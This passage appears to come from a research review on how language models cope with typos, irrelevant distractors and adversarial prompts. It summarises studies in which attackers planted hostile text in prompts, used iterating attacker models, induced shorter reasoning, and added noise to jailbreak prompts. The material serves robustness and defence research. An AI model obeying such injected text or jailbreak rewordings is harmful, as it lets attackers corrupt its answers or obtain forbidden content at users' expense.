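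Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest test against input changes not seen in training. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the test distractors under different instructions from those used in training. Before training, these distractors lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy by 9.4 points on MMLU and 19.0 points on OpenBookQA. Training with the adversary reduced the losses to 4.9 and 16.2 points, even though all the training questions were mathematical. On simple maths problems with irrelevant sentences, the loss was about 3 points both before and after training.

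Some of this improvement could come from extra reinforcement learning rather than from the adversary, because the comparison doesn't include a model with the same amount of ordinary training. The distractors hurt three other trained models, which had learned from helpful hints, about as much as they hurt the untrained model. More training alone therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, though learning to rely on hints may have made these three more vulnerable. Gemini also wrote its distractors without searching for ones that fooled the trained model, so the result shows how the model handles new distractors but not how it handles ones chosen to fool it.

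Evidence on combinations is even weaker. *Lost in the Noise* mixed random documents, unrelated chat histories and distractors that resemble the question, while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures lowered scores more than any single kind did, and all three together lowered them most. The paper doesn't report whether its training helped against these mixtures. Li and colleagues did test typos and deleted words together, but they gave no scores for each alone, so readers can't calculate the interaction.

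### Reasoning as a defence

Reasoning in steps may help a model detect a typo or disregard an irrelevant sentence. The evidence on typos conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning recovered nearly all of the loss from typing errors, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that it increased the loss for GPT-5.4.

Romanou and colleagues also ran their separate analysis of typos, deleted function words and extra spaces with Claude Opus 4.5 writing out its reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought). Reasoning corrected 4% of the answers and turned 1.7% from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.3 points. But it reduced the average loss caused by the changes by only 0.41 points, from 2.79 to 2.38.

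Reasoning raised accuracy without making the model much less sensitive to input changes. A user might reasonably accept this, since the higher starting score roughly makes up for the loss. But it doesn't show that reasoning solves the problem, and with one run per condition, a difference of 0.41 points could be partly chance. The changes also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as rated by GPT-5.

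Results against deliberate attacks look more encouraging. Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computing OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini used before answering. In their maths tests, they instructed the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker controlled that text. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

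One attack filled the space with worked examples that ended in the attacker's preferred kind of answer. Another used a language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. Attacks succeeded more often when they were longer or allowed more attempts. But for a given attack length or number of attempts, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. In a separate test with malicious instructions on a web page, more reasoning also reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

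These tests are closer to measuring output quality than most research on attacks, because a successful attack makes the model answer a maths problem incorrectly. But an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, so other wrong answers counted as failed attacks. Accuracy under attack could therefore be lower than the success rates suggest.

The protection also had limits:

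- With the times-seven goal, a little reasoning made the attack more successful at first, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.
- An attacker who could optimise the model's input vectors directly still succeeded often with enough of them, although ordinary users don't have that access.
- A prompt that induced the model to think less made o1-mini, and to a smaller extent o1-preview, easier to attack. An operator could watch for unusually short reasoning.
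- When an attacker reworded requests for forbidden content, more reasoning gave little protection. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since many of the reworded requests were arguably acceptable.

*Lost in the Noise* seems to contradict these results. It collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. With distractors that resembled the question, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. Distractors more similar to the question also led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy.

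However, the paper did not make the models reason for longer. An error in a model's reasoning may lead it to write more, in which case the extra length is a result of the error. Zaremba and colleagues varied how much reasoning they requested, so their results are better evidence of what extra reasoning does.

### Why the results on reasoning differ

| Study | Change to the prompt | Comparison | Result with more reasoning |
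|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, deleted words and spaces | Reasoning on or off | Slightly smaller loss |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Hostile text in a part marked to be ignored | Several levels of effort | Fewer successful attacks |
| *Lost in the Noise* | Plausible but irrelevant text | Short and long answers to the same question | Lower accuracy |

The kind of change probably explains much of the difference. In the OpenAI maths tests, the prompt stated which text to ignore, so a model with time to check that rule could apply it. A distractor has no such label, so the model has to decide whether it is relevant, and may build part of it into the solution while deciding. *Lost in the Noise* found that attention to the distractor was much higher when Qwen3 4B answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. With typos, the benefit of reasoning depends partly on whether they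 changed a number.

Whether extra steps help also depends on the task. They can help with a multiplication that the model can check, but checking is harder when the answer depends on which of several documents to trust. *Lost in the Noise* also gave models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean questions but lowered them when distractors were present, partly because the models relied on what the tools returned and repeated searches based on misleading text.

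The models differ too. The OpenAI study tested two models from 2024, *Brittlebench* tested one from 2025, and *Lost in the Noise* tested seven, including small open ones. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to test one model at several reasoning levels on the same questions with typos, with a labelled attack and with an unlabelled distractor, and score correctness each time.

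### Attacks and ordinary noise together

None of these studies, or those of input repair, smoothing and voting, tested a defence on prompts that contained both an attack and ordinary noise. The closest experiment, in *Lost in the Noise*, added random documents or unrelated chat histories to prompts that attackers had written to obtain forbidden content. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.1% of these prompts without additions, 49.0% with the documents and 43.1% with the chat histories. The open model gpt-oss-120b refused 82.3%, 75.9% and 79.9%, respectively.

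The added text therefore weakened the attack on one model and slightly strengthened it on the other. The experiment included no defence and measured refusals, not the quality of answers. A model trained on typos and distractors separately might cope with both at once, or each might still make it less able to withstand the other. To find out, developers would have to score the trained model under all four conditions and run a new search against it on prompts that already contain typos.
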